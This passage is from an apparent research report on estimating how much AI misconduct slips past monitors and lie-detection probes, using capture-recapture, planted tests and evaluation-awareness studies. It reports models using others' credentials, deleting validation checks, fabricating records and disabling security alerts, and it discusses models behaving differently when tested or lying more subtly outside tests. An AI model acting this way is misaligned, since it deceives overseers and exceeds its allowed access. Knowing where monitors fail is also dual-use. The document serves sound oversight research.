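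More counting can't solve the problem, because the data never include the transcripts that every detector missed. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) describes the cases caught by no method as the fundamental challenge of this approach, and warns that independence is often questionable in practice. But the company can calculate the total under several assumed correlations. The table shows the results for two detectors that found 30 and 35 transcripts, with 27 in common.

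| Assumed error correlation | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 41 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 72 | 34 |

(At 0.5, the total is 48 instead of the true 50 because the overlap was rounded to a whole number.) The same counts are compatible with one unseen case or with 34, and the estimate grows without limit as the assumed correlation approaches 0.83. The company needs evidence about the correlation from another source before it can choose a row.

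Two practical problems make the method harder to use on AI systems. The first is that the counts must include only confirmed cases. If the company in the example applied the formula to raw alarms, with about 1,034 from the text monitor, 1,029 from the probe and 31 transcripts flagged by both, it would estimate that 34,000 of its 100,000 transcripts were harmful. Checking all 2,033 flagged transcripts would take twice the audit budget.

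The other problem is that a cascade leaves most of the overlap unmeasured. If the text monitor reads only what the probe flags plus a random 5% of the rest, the company has to use the 5% sample to estimate how many cases the monitor alone would have caught. The example has 14 such transcripts, and about half the time the sample would include none of them. The monitor would then appear to have found nothing that the probe missed, and the company would estimate that there were no unseen cases.

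A company that runs both detectors on the same traffic should record which of them raised each alarm. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops methods for inspectors who did not record which defects they both found, but says estimates should be more precise with that information.

### Planted tests

In a planted test, the company adds cases it knows are harmful, so it can count the misses directly. It should run every detector on the same cases and record each result, because recall figures from separate tests can't be combined into a joint miss rate.

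Suppose a company plants 200 cases. The text monitor misses 60, the probe misses 80, and both miss 46. The joint miss rate is 23%, with a 95% interval from 18% to 29%. This interval is wide, but it excludes the 12% expected if the monitor and probe missed cases independently. With full coverage and the same editor as before, between 26% and 36% of the harm would remain.

The interval is valid only if the 200 cases are independent of one another. If the company wrote ten scenarios and made 20 variants of each, a detector that missed one variant would probably miss others of the same scenario. With a correlation of 0.5 between results on the same scenario, the 200 cases would give about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the interval would run from about 10% to 45%. Testing new kinds of misbehaviour therefore gives more information than testing extra variants of old ones.

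The company should also report joint misses separately for each kind, because the average depends on the mix. In the earlier example with equal numbers of blatant and subtle transcripts, the text monitor and one of the probes jointly missed 48% of the subtle ones and none of the blatant ones, for an average of 24%. If nine in ten real cases were subtle, the joint miss rate would be 43%, and the remaining harm would rise from 32% to 49%. Nobody knows the real mix, but with separate figures readers can try their own assumptions.

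Cooney and colleagues ran four detectors on the same lies and released their datasets, model organisms and trained detectors, so other researchers could identify which lies all four detectors missed.

Records of real misconduct can also suggest cases that a test designer might not think of. OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of compute to search for failures in its models. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that these audits found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that blocked them and fabricating records without telling the user. In another case at OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and switched off security alerts. A test limited to secret goals and deliberate lies would not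 cover that kind of failure.

### Why planted cases may be easier to catch

Cooney and colleagues selected lies that are visible in the chain of thought, which makes a low joint miss rate almost inevitable. Suppose that 60% of a model's lies are visible in its reasoning. A text monitor catches 90% of those and none of the others, while a probe catches 60% of both kinds. The joint miss rate is then 4% for the visible lies but 18% for all the model's lies.

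The selection may also make the probe look better. Cooney and colleagues call for research on how much easier a lie is to detect when another method can already expose it.

Artificial cases may also differ from real ones in how the behaviour arose. Cooney and colleagues expect their organisms to retain some similarity to prompted behaviour, because the organisms learned from models that were following instructions. A model could acquire a real habit of lying at any stage of its training, and the traces in its activations might differ depending on the stage.

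The pressures on a real model may also be stronger. Teams that build test cases have less compute, data and freedom to retrain the model than frontier developers. If ordinary training happens to favour behaviour that detectors miss, a small research project might not reproduce that effect. Cooney and colleagues suggest letting test builders train their test models against the detectors, but say it is unclear how far this can make up for the difference in scale.

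### When a model recognises a test

When a model recognises a test, it is hard to predict how its behaviour will change. Infobae describes a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that used a safety test to measure whether six OpenAI models respected warnings, and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records of real Codex use. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

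In their reasoning, the models said they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they suspected a test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the aim was to respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was to resist malicious instructions planted in their input, which is nearly the opposite goal. The researchers caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

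A company that relied on this test alone would have overestimated how often its models ignore warnings. The test was still useful for comparing models, since those that scored better in it also tended to do better in production, according to OpenAI. Planted tests of detectors may similarly show which of two detectors is better but give the wrong miss rate for both.

Other evidence also gives no simple correction. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened this awareness, and the effects on behaviour varied in size and direction between models. A company also can't solve the problem by discarding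 all cases where the model mentions a test, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 open models and found at least three traits that were only weakly related. Only one of 15 correlations between different measures of test awareness was statistically significant. A model that scores low on one measure may therefore still react to tests in ways another measure would reveal.

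Cooney and colleagues point out that a capable model might lie in an easily detectable way during a test and more subtly in real use, although they know of no study that has looked for this in lie detection. A less deliberate version of this problem seems at least as likely. If models think about being tested in most planted cases but few real ones, a detector trained or tuned on planted cases could learn to respond partly to those thoughts. It would then miss more cases in real use than in tests.

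Building planted tests from real work would make them more realistic, but small mistakes can still reveal that they are tests. Infobae reports that OpenAI found models can detect inconsistencies in simulated tool responses even when the rest of the conversation is real. Stronger models detect more of these inconsistencies, so later models may recognise a test that seemed realistic to earlier ones. Test results therefore need to be compared with production behaviour for each new model.

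### Which assumption matters most

Every term in the formula is uncertain, so a company should report the remaining harm as a range and state the assumptions behind each end. The next table starts with full coverage, independent errors and an editor that leaves 10% of the harm, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Harm that remains |
|---|---|
| No change | 21% |
| Error correlation of 0.5 | 31% |
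| Highest possible error correlation (0.80) | 37% |
| Coverage of 80% | 37% |
| Coverage of 50% | 60% |
| Detectors have half their tested recall on real misconduct | 51% |
| Editor leaves half the harm in each output | 56% |

Starting from the first row, changing any term by one percentage point moves the result by 0.8 to 0.9 points, so the term with the widest plausible range matters most. That is unlikely to be the correlation. Even at its maximum, the correlation only makes the probe redundant, which returns the company to the 37% it would have with the text monitor alone. But if coverage or the response fails completely, all the harm remains, however good the detectors are.

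Coverage is the best place to start, because its range can be wide and it is the easiest term to measure. Uncertainty about whether tested recall carries over to real misconduct can matter just as much, but it is much harder to check and isn't included in the interval from a planted test. In the example with 200 cases, the interval for the joint miss rate ran from 18% to 29%. If both detectors had half their tested recall on real misconduct, the joint miss rate would be at least 45%, even with independent errors.

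A single estimate also doesn't show how close a system may be to an unacceptable result. If a company decides it can tolerate 40% of the harm remaining, an estimate of 33% is within the limit, but a range of 21% to 45% extends past it, so managers still need to check coverage.

### What the strong and weak hopes require

The strong hope that Cooney and colleagues describe, of using a lie detector to support confident claims about a model's beliefs, puts much heavier demands on the evidence. Suppose that the probability that a model has a particular harmful goal is q. An auditor asks the model about the goal, it denies having one, and the detector raises no alarm. If the detector's miss rate is m and its false-positive rate is f, then

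probability that it has the goal = qm / (qm + (1 − q)(1 − f))

If q is 50% and the detector has the invented probe's 40% miss rate and 1% false-positive rate, the probability falls only to 29%. Cooney and colleagues' best single-layer probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on prompted lies by GLM 5.1, a large open-weight model. At a 1% false-positive rate, that implies a 17% miss rate, which would reduce the probability to 15%. At the same false-positive rate, their "did you lie?" probe, which had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 on trained lies, would reduce it only to 41%.

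To bring the probability below 5%, the detector would need a miss rate of about 5% or less. A company could demonstrate that with 56 planted lies if the detector caught every one. It would be harder to show that those lies resemble what a capable model with a hidden goal would say. With a lower q of 10%, even the invented probe brings the probability down to 4%, but most of the confidence then comes from the starting assumption.

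Cooney and colleagues still see good reasons to pursue the strong hope. The most dangerous kinds of misalignment may require a model to keep the same goal across many tasks. A single harmful action can also look like a one-off mistake, but evidence that the model has a harmful goal would suggest that it will try again.

The weak hope, that a detector is one useful tool among several, doesn't depend on claims about belief. Cooney and colleagues think a model could have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it honestly, so it may be necessary to look for harmful behaviour directly in any case. A test of the weak hope therefore needs cases in which a model does something harmful, which anyone can label by examining the action.

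The relevant measure is how much harm the probe removes beyond what the other safeguards already remove. If m is now the text monitor's miss rate, then

reduction in remaining harm = c(1 − r)(m − M)

The last factor, m − M, is the share of harmful cases that only the probe flags. With full coverage and the same editor, the probe in the invented example reduces the remaining harm by 16 percentage points if errors are independent and by 6 if their correlation is 0.5. In the planted test with 200 cases, the probe caught 14 of the 60 that the text monitor missed, or 7% of all cases (95% interval 4% to 11%). So if the planted cases resembled real ones, the probe would remove 4 to 10 percentage points of harm.

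The company should compare that gain with what it could get by lowering the text monitor's threshold instead of adding the probe. On the bell curves used earlier, lowering the threshold until the monitor raised as many false alarms as the two detectors together would increase its recall from 70% to 79%. Adding the probe's flags catches more than this only if the error correlation is below about 0.4. At 0.5, the two detectors together would flag 77% of harmful transcripts, so the company would catch more by lowering the threshold, unless it used the probe's scores to rank cases. It can find out which option works better by trying each on the same planted cases.
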